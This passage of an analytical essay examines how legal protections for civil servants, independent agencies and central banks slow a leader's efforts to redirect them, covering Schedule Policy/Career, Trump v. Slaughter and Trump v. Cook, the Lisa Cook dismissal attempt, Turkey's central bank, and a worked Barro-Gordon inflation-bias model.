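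The largest open question concerns inferior officers, who are supervised by another officer below the president. Older cases hold that Congress may restrict the dismissal of such officers when it lets a department head appoint them, and much of the civil service's protection rests on those cases. If the president could bypass the department head and dismiss anyone who uses executive power, many officials could lose that protection. *SCOTUS*, a note by the law firm Jones Day, says the decision allows that argument without settling it.

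Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried that the president now also controls some legislative and judicial powers that Congress gave these agencies because it expected them to be independent. To take those powers back, Congress would probably need enough votes to override a veto. The Congressional Research Service lists milder options, such as requiring a quorum or a supermajority before a board can act. Either would give the Senate or the minority party some control, but could also stop the agency from doing anything.

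### Career staff and Schedule Policy/Career

Of about 2.3 million federal employees in January 2025, roughly 4,000 were political appointees whom a president could dismiss at will. Trump has tried to make more employees dismissible at will by moving career posts into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career. He created the first version, Schedule F, in October 2020, but President Biden revoked it soon after taking office. In 2024 Biden's Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued a rule to strengthen career staff's protections. Trump revived the category by executive order on 20 January 2025, and OPM published the final rule implementing it in February 2026.

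Agency heads had proposed moving about 50,000 posts, or 2 percent of the workforce, into Schedule P/C, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule*. A presidential order of 3 June 2026 then moved the first group, which press reports put at about 8,000. That alone would roughly triple the number of people the president can dismiss at will. Agencies had begun to advertise jobs in the category by August, according to an analysis by the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit group, in Wagner (2026), *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions*.

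Employees in these posts can't appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board or challenge the reclassification itself, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026). They can still sue over discrimination or retaliation. The ban on dismissing them for political reasons or for whistleblowing remains, but OPM (2026) says their own agencies will enforce it instead of the Office of Special Counsel, a separate watchdog. An official who reports her agency head for wrongdoing will therefore depend on that agency for protection.

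The administration justifies the rule by saying that career staff resist the president's policies. OPM adviser Noah Peters adds, in FEDmanager's *Career Rule Putting Civil Service Protections at Risk for 50000 Federal Workers*, that agencies shouldn't have to go through layers of appeals to dismiss someone for misconduct or poor work. Slow appeals are a problem for managers across the whole workforce, so a rule aimed at poor performance would have little reason to single out posts that influence policy.

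The lawsuits mainly dispute the meaning of one phrase in the 1978 act, which denies protection to positions of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". OPM reads this as covering career posts that influence policy. The Government Accountability Project's *Amended Complaint* (2026), which the whistleblower group filed on 24 June with an association of federal employees and retirees, argues that the phrase has always meant political appointees. It traces similar wording to 1953, when President Eisenhower created a separate category for jobs that change hands with the administration. The plaintiffs also say that current employees earned their protection under the law and can't lose it without notice and a hearing. Another group of unions and environmental employees had updated its challenge in March. In the summer of 2026 the rule was in force and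 the cases were undecided.

The administration has also dismissed career staff without reclassifying them, claiming that the Constitution overrides the 1978 act. This argument has so far fared badly in the lower courts. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman ruled that the Justice Department had unlawfully dismissed Maurene Comey, a career prosecutor, in July 2025. He found that *Slaughter* doesn't apply to inferior officers and that almost two centuries of Supreme Court decisions went against the government, according to The Pulse of NH's *Judge rules Trump DOJ 'unlawfully' fired Maurene Comey*. The department said it would appeal. In *Article II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service protections*, Chuzi (2026), a lawyer for dismissed employees, argues that this ruling and a similar one in July about a FEMA official will help others who received the same kind of dismissal letter.

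Even after a complete win for career staff, an employee's right to appeal would offer less protection if the president could dismiss the people who hear the appeal. *Slaughter* exposes members of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears these appeals, to dismissal by the president. Trump dismissed one member, Cathy Harris, in February 2025, and the Supreme Court let him keep her out of office that May.

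### Europe, Britain and the gap between law and practice

European Union law relies more on banning instructions. Its directives require national energy regulators to make decisions without taking orders from governments, and the regulators' board members serve fixed terms of five to seven years. National parliaments can't undo these rules on their own, because EU law overrides national statutes. But enforcement can be slow. Hungary cut short its data protection commissioner's six-year term at the end of 2011 by replacing his office with a new authority. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in April 2014 that this broke EU law, but the commissioner did not get his job back.

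Britain relies more on convention. Parliament can change any agency's powers by ordinary law, and a government with a majority usually controls Parliament. But civil servants keep their jobs when the government changes, and ministers bring in only around a hundred political advisers. Ministers can still push out senior officials. Kwasi Kwarteng removed the Treasury's top official, Tom Scholar, within days of becoming chancellor in 2022. In January 2025 the chair of the competition regulator, Marcus Bokkerink, stepped down after ministers decided they wanted someone more focused on economic growth.

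Studies of West European regulators disagree about how much formal independence, as written in statute, matters in practice. In *De facto independence after delegation* (2007), Martino Maggetti compared 16 regulators and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. Hanretty and Koop found that it made an important difference, as did the rule of law and the number of political actors who could veto a change.

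Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik's *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (2016) examined more than 700 senior appointments at over 100 agencies in 16 countries. The more independent an agency was in law, the more likely its appointees were to have ties to a governing party. A plausible explanation is that ministers who can't give an agency orders take more care over who runs it. If so, legal protection shifts political influence to appointments and makes that influence hard for the next government to undo.

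Such appointees could be a useful obstacle to a captured leader, because a previous government chose them. But if the captor has time to make the appointments, the protection will work in the captor's favour.

### Accountability to voters or a missing check

Roberts's main argument for removal power is that voters need to know whom to blame. If a commission makes a bad decision and the president can't dismiss its members, he can truthfully say it wasn't his fault. Roberts also argues that insulated agencies are still subject to politics, because they come to depend on Congress instead of the president. He cites a 2001 article by Kagan, who joined the dissent.

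The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* gives an example of the harm an unaccountable agency can do. The Consumer Product Safety Commission pursued a small Oklahoma company for four years, and the commission's own administrative judge sided with the company. The commission eventually dropped the case, but first it cancelled the judge's ruling so that no other company could rely on it. This is a good argument for stronger rights in agency hearings but a weaker one for removal power, because few presidents would ever hear of such a case and hardly any voter would choose a president because of it.

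Slaughter's side argues that commissioners who fear dismissal can't judge cases on their merits. In NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*, Slaughter says her dismissal threatened agency leaders' ability to work free of political considerations and corrupt schemes. A company under investigation now has a way to get its case dropped if it has influence at the White House.

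For-cause protection at the FTC had constrained presidents less than Roberts's argument suggests. Trump named a new chair on his first day, as the law allowed, and the previous chair resigned within weeks. That left two members from each party. The Senate confirmed a third Republican in April 2025, so Trump would have had a majority a few weeks after the dismissals anyway. The dismissals did remove two people who could see the commission's files and object in public.

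That is a small gain for an elected president who wants to change competition policy, but a large one for someone who secretly controls him. Madison described a chain in which officials depend on the president and the president depends on the community. If the president depends on someone else instead, voters still blame him for that person's choices. Two dissenting commissioners couldn't stop this, but they might notice a strange pattern of dropped cases.

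### What the law adds, and when a leader ignores it

Legal protection helps most when an agency has few allies, because a lawsuit needs only one person with a valid claim and money for a lawyer, while a campaign needs newspapers, professions and legislators. After Hurricane Katrina, when FEMA's reputation was at its worst, Congress barred its parent department from substantially reducing its functions. Twenty years later, unions used that law to challenge the department's plan to halve FEMA's staff, and in September 2026 a judge ruled the plan unlawful (Los Angeles Times, *Federal judge rules Trump administration plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts*, 2026). The plan had never taken full effect, but thousands of staff had already left.

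The timing of a ruling can matter as much as the result. In the earlier bridge example, the minister who hardly cared about losing support expected to gain 10 points from reopening the bridges and lose 1.8. Suppose his gain builds up evenly over a four-year term and a court is certain to close the bridges again after m months. He then gains only 10 × m/48 points, so even certain defeat deters him only if it comes within about 8.6 months, when his gain is still less than 1.8.

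Several recent American rulings took many months. From 2025, the Office of Personnel Management had applicants for career jobs, including crane operators, write essays on how they would advance Trump's policies. *US judge blocks Trump administrations loyalty question for job applicants* (News, 2026) reports that a judge blocked the question in September 2026, after it had appeared in more than 70,000 job postings. Comey waited 15 months for a ruling on her dismissal. She had taken another job by then, so the judge reinstated her only for the months before she took it.

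A court may also rule quickly but order no remedy. In September 2025 a judge found that OPM had acted unlawfully earlier that year when it directed agencies to dismiss thousands of recently hired staff, but he didn't order their reinstatement (Bloomberg Government, *Trump HR Office Illegally Directed Worker Firings, Judge Rules*, 2025). On appeal the government argued that the 25,000 workers were "simply out of luck" (quoted in Law360, *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck': Feds Defend Layoffs At 9th Circ*).

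The law protected employees much better when a judge acted before the damage was done. During the 2025 government shutdown, seven agencies sent layoff notices to about 4,200 employees, and a judge blocked the layoffs within days. Common Dreams' *'Working People Won': Unions Score Deal to Shield Federal Workers* reports that employees who had lost their jobs got them back and the government later agreed to drop the policy.

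These protections depend on officials obeying the courts. In *258. DOJ and the East Potomac Golf Links* (2026), about a dispute over a public golf course, law professor Steve Vladeck describes judges' growing frustration with the government's failure to comply with their orders. In early 2025, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) gave members of DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting team, access to the personal records of millions of employees, while some career database administrators temporarily lost their access. Judge Denise Cote ruled in October 2026 that giving DOGE this access had broken privacy law. OPM said that it had since improved its safeguards, but Cote replied that even the strictest procedures "cannot secure compliance by those willing to disregard them" (MeriTalk, *Judge Rules OPM Violated Privacy Act by Giving DOGE Broad Access*).

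A leader who dismisses an official illegally still needs other people to cooperate. Someone has to cancel her pass, stop her salary and take instructions from her replacement. A statute or court order against the dismissal makes it safer for these people to refuse, as does having tenure themselves.

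## Central banks

A central bank issues a country's money, lends to commercial banks in a crisis and sets the short-term interest rate that affects the cost of most other borrowing. The US Federal Reserve (Fed) kept its protection from dismissal on the same day that the FTC lost its own in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Most rich countries have chosen to keep politicians from setting interest rates, even though leaders rarely welcome limits on their power.

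### Why leaders tie their own hands

During the Revolutionary War the Continental Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless, and George Washington warned that his troops might mutiny. Chief Justice Roberts begins his opinion in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) with this episode. Congress responded by setting up a bank to keep the currency sound, with directors who answered only to private shareholders. In 1791 Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury secretary, wanted the same arrangement for the First Bank of the United States because he feared that even a suspicion of political manipulation would ruin the bank's credit.

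A government that can print money has trouble convincing lenders that it will keep prices stable. Once they have lent, it gains from inflation because it repays them in money that buys less. Lenders expect this and charge a higher interest rate from the start, which the government pays even if it never meant to print money. A leader who gives up control of the money supply can therefore borrow more cheaply.

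In 1977 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a problem economists call time inconsistency, in which the best policy to announce is no longer the best policy to carry out once people have acted on the announcement. In 1983 Robert Barro and David Gordon worked out a version in which policymakers are tempted to create jobs.

### The inflation bias

Suppose a prime minister chooses the inflation rate herself. She dislikes inflation, and she also wants output to be higher than the economy normally produces, perhaps because an election is near. Her loss in any year is

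loss = π² + w × (shortfall of output from her target)²

where π is inflation, measured from the rate she would ideally like, and w is how much she cares about output.

Inflation raises output only if it takes people by surprise. Workers and firms agree wages in advance, based on expected inflation, e. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more people. Each point of surprise inflation raises output by b percent. If a policymaker's target is k percent above normal output, the shortfall is k − b(π − e), where π is actual inflation.

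One more point of inflation costs her 2π, and it saves her 2wb times the shortfall. She therefore raises inflation until the two are equal:

π = wb × [k − b(π − e)]

The public knows what she wants, so it expects the inflation she will choose. Then e equals π, the surprise disappears, and

π = wbk

The inflation bias equals the weight the policymaker puts on output, times the response of output to surprise inflation, times the gap between her output target and normal output. The country gets higher inflation every year and no extra output.

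With w = 0.25, b = 2 and k = 4, the bias is 2 percent. If people expect no inflation, her best choice is 1 percent. If they expect 1 percent, it is 1.5 percent, and if they expect 1.5 percent, it is 1.75 percent. Her best choice matches what people expect only at 2 percent, where she has no reason to surprise anyone.

| What people expect | What she delivers | Output compared with normal | Her loss |
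|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Normal | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 percent higher | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | Normal | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 percent lower | 16 |

She would prefer the first row, with a loss of 4, but nobody believes she would stay there when the second row is available, so she ends up in the third row with a loss of 8. Announcing stable prices and sticking to them would make things worse at first. It would cause a recession, because people who expect 2 percent inflation have already built it into their wages.

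Alan Blinder, who was vice chair of the Fed in the 1990s, said that he and his colleagues never tried to push output above its normal level. If he is right, the model predicts no inflation bias when central bankers set monetary policy. But the model was always more plausible as an account of politicians, so Blinder's experience is a reason to let central bankers decide.

### Rogoff's banker

In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed that the leader hand control of interest rates to someone who cares more than she does about keeping inflation low (a smaller w). The public would then expect less inflation, and actual inflation would be lower.

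Rogoff showed that appointing a banker who cares only about inflation goes too far, because economies suffer shocks that nobody foresaw when they agreed wages, such as a jump in the price of oil. A banker with weight v on output lets output fall by 1/(1 + vb²) of the shock and absorbs the rest by allowing some inflation. Suppose the typical shock is 4 percent of output, up or down. The last column below shows the average loss by the prime minister's own standards, whoever is in charge.

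| Who sets interest rates | Weight on output | Average inflation | Output lost after a 4 percent shock | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prime minister | 0.25 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| A banker with a third of her concern for output | 0.083 | 0.7 | 3 | 6.9 |
| A banker who ignores output | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

She does best with the second banker, even though in most years she would prefer looser monetary policy than he sets.

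Bennett McCallum objected in 1995 that delegation only moves the problem. After people have signed their wage contracts, a prime minister who can dismiss the banker is as tempted to do that as she was to inflate. In the first table, surprise inflation is worth 2 points to her when people expect stable prices, so the arrangement is believable only if she would lose more than 2 points by dismissing the banker. Susanne Lohmann had given a reason in 1992 for not making that loss infinite. If the leader can overrule the banker at a known loss to herself, the banker will give way in an extreme crisis and hold firm the rest of the time. In both arguments, independence depends on how much a leader loses by interfering, which also protected the agencies in Carpenter's history.

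### Bond investors as allies

A central bank's most reliable defenders are people who would lose money from inflation. Investors who own government bonds receive fixed payments, which inflation makes less valuable, so they sell if they think a leader is about to take over the central bank. Bond prices then fall, long-term interest rates rise, and mortgages and government debt become more expensive. The women's clubs that helped Wiley needed years to organise, but bond investors can act without organising, and the leader sees the result within minutes.

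In April 2025 President Trump called the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, a "major loser" for not cutting interest rates. US shares fell by more than 2 percent that day and the dollar reached its lowest level in three years. Investors were also worried about tariffs, so concern about Powell's position explains only part of these declines. The next day Trump said that he had no intention of dismissing Powell. In July, press reports that he was about to dismiss Powell pushed up long-term interest rates, and Trump denied the reports within about an hour.

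Markets protect a central bank less well against a slow campaign. When Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, in August 2025, bond prices hardly moved, perhaps because investors expected the courts to stop him. *Fed-Gouverneurin Lisa Cook* (2026), a November report on her case by a German investor site, relays a forecast that her removal would weaken the dollar and raise long-term interest rates. It also relays a claim that prices already reflected most of this risk, and an estimate by the investment bank TD Cowen that Trump had about a 25 percent chance of succeeding. The claim and the estimate don't fit together well, because investors who thought removal was that unlikely should still have had most of their selling to do. But if investors do sell in advance, the leader has less to lose by going ahead.

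Finance can also be a political liability. Congress chartered the Second Bank of the United States in 1816 for twenty years, and the US president appointed five of its 25 directors. Nicholas Biddle, the bank's president, applied to renew the charter in 1832, four years early. His allies thought Andrew Jackson would not dare veto the bill in an election year. Jackson vetoed it in July, in a message that attacked the bank for making the rich richer at the expense of farmers and labourers, and Congress could not override him. He then won re-election against Henry Clay, who supported the bank, with 219 of 286 electoral votes.

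The charter still had more than three years to run, but Jackson decided to take the government's deposits out of the bank. By law only the Treasury secretary could do this, and the secretary, William Duane, refused. Jackson dismissed him in September 1833 and appointed Roger Taney, who removed the deposits. Biddle called in loans to show the country how much it needed his bank, and the hardship this caused strengthened Jackson's case that one private institution had too much power.

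Biddle's supporters were rich and organised, but their anger did Jackson no political harm because most voters were on his side. Roberts blames the later financial panics in large part on Jackson's campaign. Some economic historians disagree about the first of these panics. Peter Temin, for example, argued in 1969 that the boom and crash of the 1830s came mainly from international flows of silver and from British credit.

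Congress made the Fed permanent in 1927, so a president cannot end it by vetoing a charter renewal, as Andrew Jackson did with the Second Bank of the United States. The president would need a new law or control of the Fed's members.

### How many votes can a president fill?

The Fed's Board of Governors has seven members, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent for 14-year terms. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, consists of the seven governors and five of the twelve regional Federal Reserve Bank presidents. The president of the New York bank always votes, and the other eleven share four votes that rotate each year. Each regional bank belongs to commercial banks, and its directors choose its president, subject to the governors' approval.

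One governor's term on the seven-member Federal Reserve Board ends on 31 January of every even year. A president who takes office in January 2025 can therefore fill two seats in his first four years, in 2026 and 2028. If he wins a second consecutive term and nobody leaves early, he will fill a fourth seat and gain a majority only in his eighth year.

| What happens in one four-year term | Governors he has chosen, of 7 | Votes on interest rates, of 12 |
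|---|---|---|
| Two terms end and nobody else leaves | 2 | 2 |
| He also removes two governors, or two resign | 4 | 4 |
| He can remove governors at will, and removes all of them | 7 | 7 |

Without help from the regional Fed presidents, a U.S. president needs the support of all seven members of the Federal Reserve's board to control the committee that sets interest rates. But a board majority of four has powers beyond its votes on the committee. It can refuse to reappoint a regional president and can remove one if it gives its reasons in writing. It also sets the interest rate that the Fed pays banks on their deposits, which is the main tool for carrying out the committee's decisions. A determined majority could probably take over the whole system, although the regional Fed banks would sue and investors would notice.

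Governors often leave well before their terms end, so presidents usually fill more than two seats. When Trump returned to office, two governors he had appointed in his first term, Michelle Bowman and Christopher Waller, were still on the board. In December 2025 the board reappointed eleven of the twelve regional presidents for five years (the twelfth was retiring), which gave a later majority less opportunity to replace them.

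### The attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook

Adriana Kugler, a Biden appointee, resigned as a Federal Reserve governor in August 2025, a few months before her term was due to end. Trump gave her seat to Stephen Miran, one of his economic advisers. Trump then had three appointees on the board and needed one more for a majority.

On 20 August William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, published a letter accusing Cook of mortgage fraud. He said that in 2021, before she joined the Fed, she had claimed two homes at once as her principal residence to get better loan terms. Less than 30 minutes later, Trump called on her to resign. On 25 August he sent her a letter saying he was dismissing her for cause, although her term ran until 2038. No president had tried to dismiss a Fed governor in the institution's 111-year history.

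Cook denies the charge. Her lawyer, Abbe Lowell, says she had mostly lived in the Michigan house since 2005 and the description of her Atlanta flat was an isolated mistake. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump moves ahead with effort to fire Fed governor* (2026), he points to an earlier application to the same lender that called the flat a vacation home.

Cook sued, and on 9 September a district judge ruled that she could stay in office while the case continued. The Fed had already said it would obey the courts, and Cook voted on interest rates the following week.

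### The investigation of Powell and the choice of Warsh

Powell's term as chair was due to end in May 2026. In January he announced in a video that the Fed had received grand jury subpoenas. Prosecutors were examining whether he had lied to the Senate Banking Committee about the cost of renovating the Fed's headquarters.

Judge James Boasberg cancelled the subpoenas in March, finding that they were a pretext for pressing Powell to vote for lower interest rates or resign. CBS News' *Justice Department drops probe into Fed Chair Jerome Powell* reports that the judge refused to reconsider, and that two prosecutors and an investigator arrived unannounced at the building site, where the Fed turned them away. Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney for Washington, closed the investigation on 24 April. She left the matter to the Fed's inspector general and said she would reopen the case if the facts justified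 it.

Pirro had a political reason to stop as well as a legal one. Trump had chosen Kevin Warsh, a Fed governor from 2006 to 2011, as the next chair. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, refused to vote for any Fed nominee until the investigation ended. The Republicans' majority on the Banking Committee was so narrow that his refusal was enough to hold up Warsh's nomination. Tillis could do this because he was not seeking re-election and no longer needed Trump's support. A senator hoping for another term might have given in.

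Warsh promised the committee that interest-rate policy would stay strictly independent, and he became chair on 22 May. By tradition the outgoing chair also leaves the board. Ya Libnan's *US DOJ drops criminal probe into Fed chair Jerome Powell* (2026) quotes Powell as saying earlier that he would not leave until the investigation was "well and truly over". He kept his governor's seat, which he can hold until January 2028, and was the first departing chair since 1948 to do so, according to *Fed-Zinserhöhung* (2026), another German investors' article. Warsh took Miran's seat, so Trump still had three appointees on the board. The pressure on Powell had led him to stay, which denied Trump the vacancy he needed to appoint a fourth.

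The inspector general reported on 30 September that he had found no grounds for a criminal referral, though he criticised lax oversight of the renovation. The Justice Department then said it was not reopening the case, but *DOJ will not reopen criminal probe into Fed's Powell, spokesperson says* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the attorney general had not ruled out action if evidence of wrongdoing appeared.

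### *Trump v. Cook*

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to let Trump remove Cook while her lawsuit continued. Roberts wrote the opinion, and Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh and Jackson joined him.

Roberts decided the case on procedure. He held that before a president removes an official with a fixed term and for-cause protection, the official must receive notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. This does not require a trial, and written submissions may be enough. Trump had given Cook no such chance. In a footnote, Roberts wrote that nothing prevented the president from trying again to remove Cook.

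The Court also rejected the government's broader arguments, any of which would have left the protection nearly worthless. The government argued that courts could not review whether a president had cause or, failing that, that any concern about a governor's conduct or integrity was cause enough and that a wrongly dismissed governor could only collect back pay. Cook argued that cause meant misconduct in office. Roberts took a position between the two, in which cause depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. A court may also ask whether the president simply wants a more agreeable replacement. He reasoned that if any mistake could justify dismissal, every governor would know it and might vote accordingly.

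The Court did not decide whether Cook had done anything wrong or whether the mortgage documents amounted to cause, so lower courts have to settle both questions.

The majority also held that the Fed's protection is constitutional, although the government had not challenged it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) summarises the dissents. Justice Thomas would have struck down the protection had he reached the question. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Gorsuch, objected to settling so many new questions on an undeveloped record. Justice Barrett thought a few paragraphs were not enough to explain the "serious tension" with *Slaughter*.

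Barrett has a point. Roberts relies on the First and Second Banks, which early Congresses kept out of presidential control. But private shareholders chose most of those banks' directors, whereas the president appoints all seven Fed governors. The governors also write and enforce rules for private banks, which is the kind of work that made the FTC an executive agency in *Slaughter*. The better defence of the ruling is that removing the protection would have let a president replace the whole board in a few months.

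### The White House inquiry

Trump used the footnote. In early August his aide Dan Scavino wrote to Cook that the president was considering removing her, and gave her until 26 August to respond. The letter largely repeated the original allegations. In October Trump set up a three-member "committee of inquiry" to hold a hearing and recommend whether there was cause to remove her. Its members are Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser, and two other Trump appointees, Andrea Lucas and Keith Sonderling.

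Campbell (2026), in *To fire Cook from the Fed, Trump looks to channel Taft*, notes that only one president has completed a for-cause removal of this kind. Taft had dismissed Pinchot without a hearing, but he removed two customs appraisers in 1913 after a committee had investigated them. That precedent offers little guidance on a dispute over interest rates.

The White House called Cook to appear in early November, then moved the closed hearing to 14 December (Ballard Spahr, *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook*, 2026). In mid-October her lawyers called the panel "demonstrably biased" but left open whether she would attend (PBS News, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing*, 2026). In mid-November Lowell said she would not take part. He wanted Hassett removed from the panel and the rules on disclosing evidence changed. The administration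 had warned her that the committee might draw adverse conclusions from her absence (Los Angeles Times, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026).

Cook takes a risk by staying away from the hearing. She won in June because she had had no chance to respond, and the government can now say that she declined one. Lowell argues that a hearing before the president's own advisers is a façade for a decision already made. A court would have to decide whether the committee meets the standard Roberts set, and his opinion requires only modest procedure. Her stronger argument is probably about whether there is cause to remove her.

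At the start of December 2026, more than fifteen months after Trump's dismissal letter, Cook was still serving and voting as a governor. The committee had not yet heard the case. If it recommends removal and Trump agrees, she will almost certainly ask the district court again to let her stay in office.

The November midterms made a replacement harder to install, because Democrats won the Senate and take control in January. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kevin Warsh Inherits a Fed Board He Cannot Reshape* (2026) cites Nick Timiraos, the *Wall Street Journal*'s Fed reporter, as saying that Warsh may have to work with the board he inherited. The Senate can reject new governors but cannot stop dismissals, which can shift the board's balance even if no one is replaced. Without Cook, Trump's three appointees would hold three of the six filled seats, and if Powell also left, they would hold three of five.

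But Trump's appointees have not voted as he wished. In September 2026 the committee under Warsh raised its rate by a quarter of a point, the first rise in more than three years, according to CBS News' *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation*. In October it voted ten to two to leave the rate between 3.75 and 4 percent. Cook and Beth Hammack of the Cleveland Fed voted for another rise. Cook said in November that the Fed could not risk being patient, according to The Korea Times' *Fed's Cook says rate hikes needed to lower high inflation* (2026). Waller, a Trump appointee who had voted for a cut in January, was by then open to raising the rate by half a point at once.

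Inflation explains much of the September rate rise. El Cronista's *Kevin Warsh y el fantasma de 2018* (2026) puts the Fed's preferred measure of inflation at 3.8 percent in October, nearly twice the target. Cutting rates in those conditions would have alarmed investors and most of Warsh's colleagues, so the rise does not prove that he would defy Trump on a closer decision. It does suggest that someone who gains control of a president gets less influence over the Fed from appointing a governor than the seat count implies.

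### Turkey

Turkey gave its central bank legal independence in 2001, when inflation was close to 70 percent, and by 2004 inflation had fallen below 10 percent. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan opposed high interest rates and argued that they cause inflation, a view nearly all economists reject. In July 2018 his decrees gave him the power to appoint the bank's governor and removed the governor's fixed five-year term. He dismissed three governors in the next three years.

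| Governor | How the governor left | Policy interest rate | Annual inflation just before leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murat Çetinkaya | Dismissed, July 2019 | 24 percent | 15.7 percent |
| Murat Uysal | Dismissed, November 2020 | Cut from 24 to 8.25, then raised to 10.25 | 11.9 percent |
| Naci Ağbal | Dismissed, March 2021 | Raised from 10.25 to 19 | 15.6 percent |
| Şahap Kavcıoğlu | Replaced, June 2023 | Cut from 19 to 8.5 | 39.6 percent |
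| Hafize Gaye Erkan | Resigned, February 2024 | Raised from 8.5 to 45 | 64.9 percent |

Erdoğan dismissed Ağbal four months into the job, two days after the bank raised interest rates, and replaced him with Kavcıoğlu, a former member of parliament for the ruling party who had criticised rate rises in a newspaper column. The lira fell by as much as 15 percent when markets opened. In October 2021 Erdoğan dismissed three members of the bank's rate-setting committee, and the bank kept cutting rates. The lira lost 44 percent of its value against the dollar that year, and official inflation reached 85.5 percent in October 2022.

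Prices rose quickly in many countries after the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but US inflation peaked at about 9 percent. Turkey's own policy caused most of its inflation above that level.

Investors were supposed to deter Erdoğan, but for two years they did not react strongly enough to stop him. Many foreign investors had already sold their Turkish bonds and had little left to sell. He also won re-election in May 2023 with inflation near 40 percent. He waited until after the election to appoint a finance minister whom investors trusted and to let the bank raise its interest rate, which reached 50 percent in March 2024. The effects of replacing a governor overnight lasted for years, and inflation was still about 31 percent at the end of 2025.

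### What comparative studies find

Carola Binder looked for cases of political pressure like Turkey's in reports on 118 central banks by two country-risk publishers, covering 2010 to 2018. In an average year, about one bank in ten was reported to face such pressure, almost always to loosen monetary policy. Banks with strong legal independence faced it too. Pressure was associated with higher and more persistent inflation. The study can't fully separate cause from effect, because politicians may put more pressure on a bank when the economy is already in trouble, and analysts may notice pressure mainly where inflation is a problem.

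Thomas Drechsel studied the United States in more depth. He counted personal contacts between presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016 and found that Richard Nixon had about 160 while Bill Clinton had 6. Because contact doesn't always involve pressure, Drechsel used the months before the 1972 election, when Nixon is known to have pushed Fed chair Arthur Burns for lower rates, to identify pressure in the data. He estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon's, kept up for six months, raises the price level by around 7 or 8 percent in the long run and does not increase output. This closely matches the Barro and Gordon model, but the estimate relies heavily on Nixon's relationship with Burns, at a time when other things were also raising prices.

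Earlier studies compared central banks' legal independence with inflation. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers examined 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, had average inflation of about 3 percent. New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent ones, had about 8 percent. Economic growth was no different, so low inflation did not appear to reduce growth.

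Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) extended the comparison to 72 countries. They found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, the turnover rate of governors, a rough measure of actual independence, was a better predictor. However, Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan followed governors in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that high inflation made a governor more likely to lose the job, so part of the correlation reflects inflation's effect on turnover.

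### Whether low-inflation politics come first

Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that laws making central banks independent do little by themselves to lower inflation. Where the financial industry is strong and opposes inflation, he argued, it defends the central bank, and the country gets both an independent bank and stable prices. Once he accounted for the strength of this opposition, legal independence no longer predicted inflation. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997) reached a similar conclusion. Across 62 countries, they found that openness to trade and past inflation helped explain inflation rates, while central bank independence made little difference. Germany fits the view that laws do little by themselves, because many of its voters feared inflation after the currency collapsed in 1923, and a chancellor who attacked the central bank would have been unpopular.

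Critics are right that comparing average inflation across countries can't establish what a law does. A sudden change of law is better evidence. On 6 May 1997, Britain's new Labour government surprised investors by letting the Bank of England set interest rates. Investors' long-term inflation expectations, inferred from bond prices, fell by roughly half a percentage point soon afterwards. British voters' attitudes to inflation had not changed that week, so they don't explain the fall. But investors may have been responding to what they learned about the new government's intentions as well as to the law.

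Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan combined 59 studies in 2010 and found a real link between independence and lower inflation in rich countries, though it varied with the measure and the period. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and colleagues (2008) offered an explanation for this kind of variation. Reforms that made central banks independent reduced inflation most in countries with moderate limits on their leaders. The reforms added little where leaders were already tightly constrained, and leaders who faced hardly any constraints ignored them.

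A law can hold a president to a policy that powerful people still want, which is roughly the situation in the United States in 2026. Consistent with Posen's argument, the law protects a central bank much less when the leader's own supporters have turned against the bank, as Biddle found in 1832, or when no court or legislature will enforce the law.

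## Which parts of government are slowest to redirect

Redirection time is how long a government body takes to change what it does after a leader decides it should. Turkey's president replaced a central bank governor overnight in 2021, while Lisa Cook was still voting at the Federal Reserve more than fifteen months after Trump told her she was dismissed. A delay like that gives courts, legislators and voters time to notice what a leader is doing, which matters most if someone else is steering the leader.

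To redirect a government body, a leader may have to replace its head, replace or intimidate its staff, get it to make different decisions, and defend those decisions against courts and other opponents. He can often skip some of these steps. If the director of the Bridge Inspectorate signs the reopening orders herself, a minister who wants a bridge open only has to find a willing director. If each order needs the signature of the engineer who examined the bridge, he also has to replace the engineers or pressure them to sign.

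### USAID

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) ran most American foreign aid, including HIV treatment and famine relief. On 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to office, Trump froze foreign aid for a 90-day review. Devex's *The unraveling of USAID* reports that no such review ever became public.

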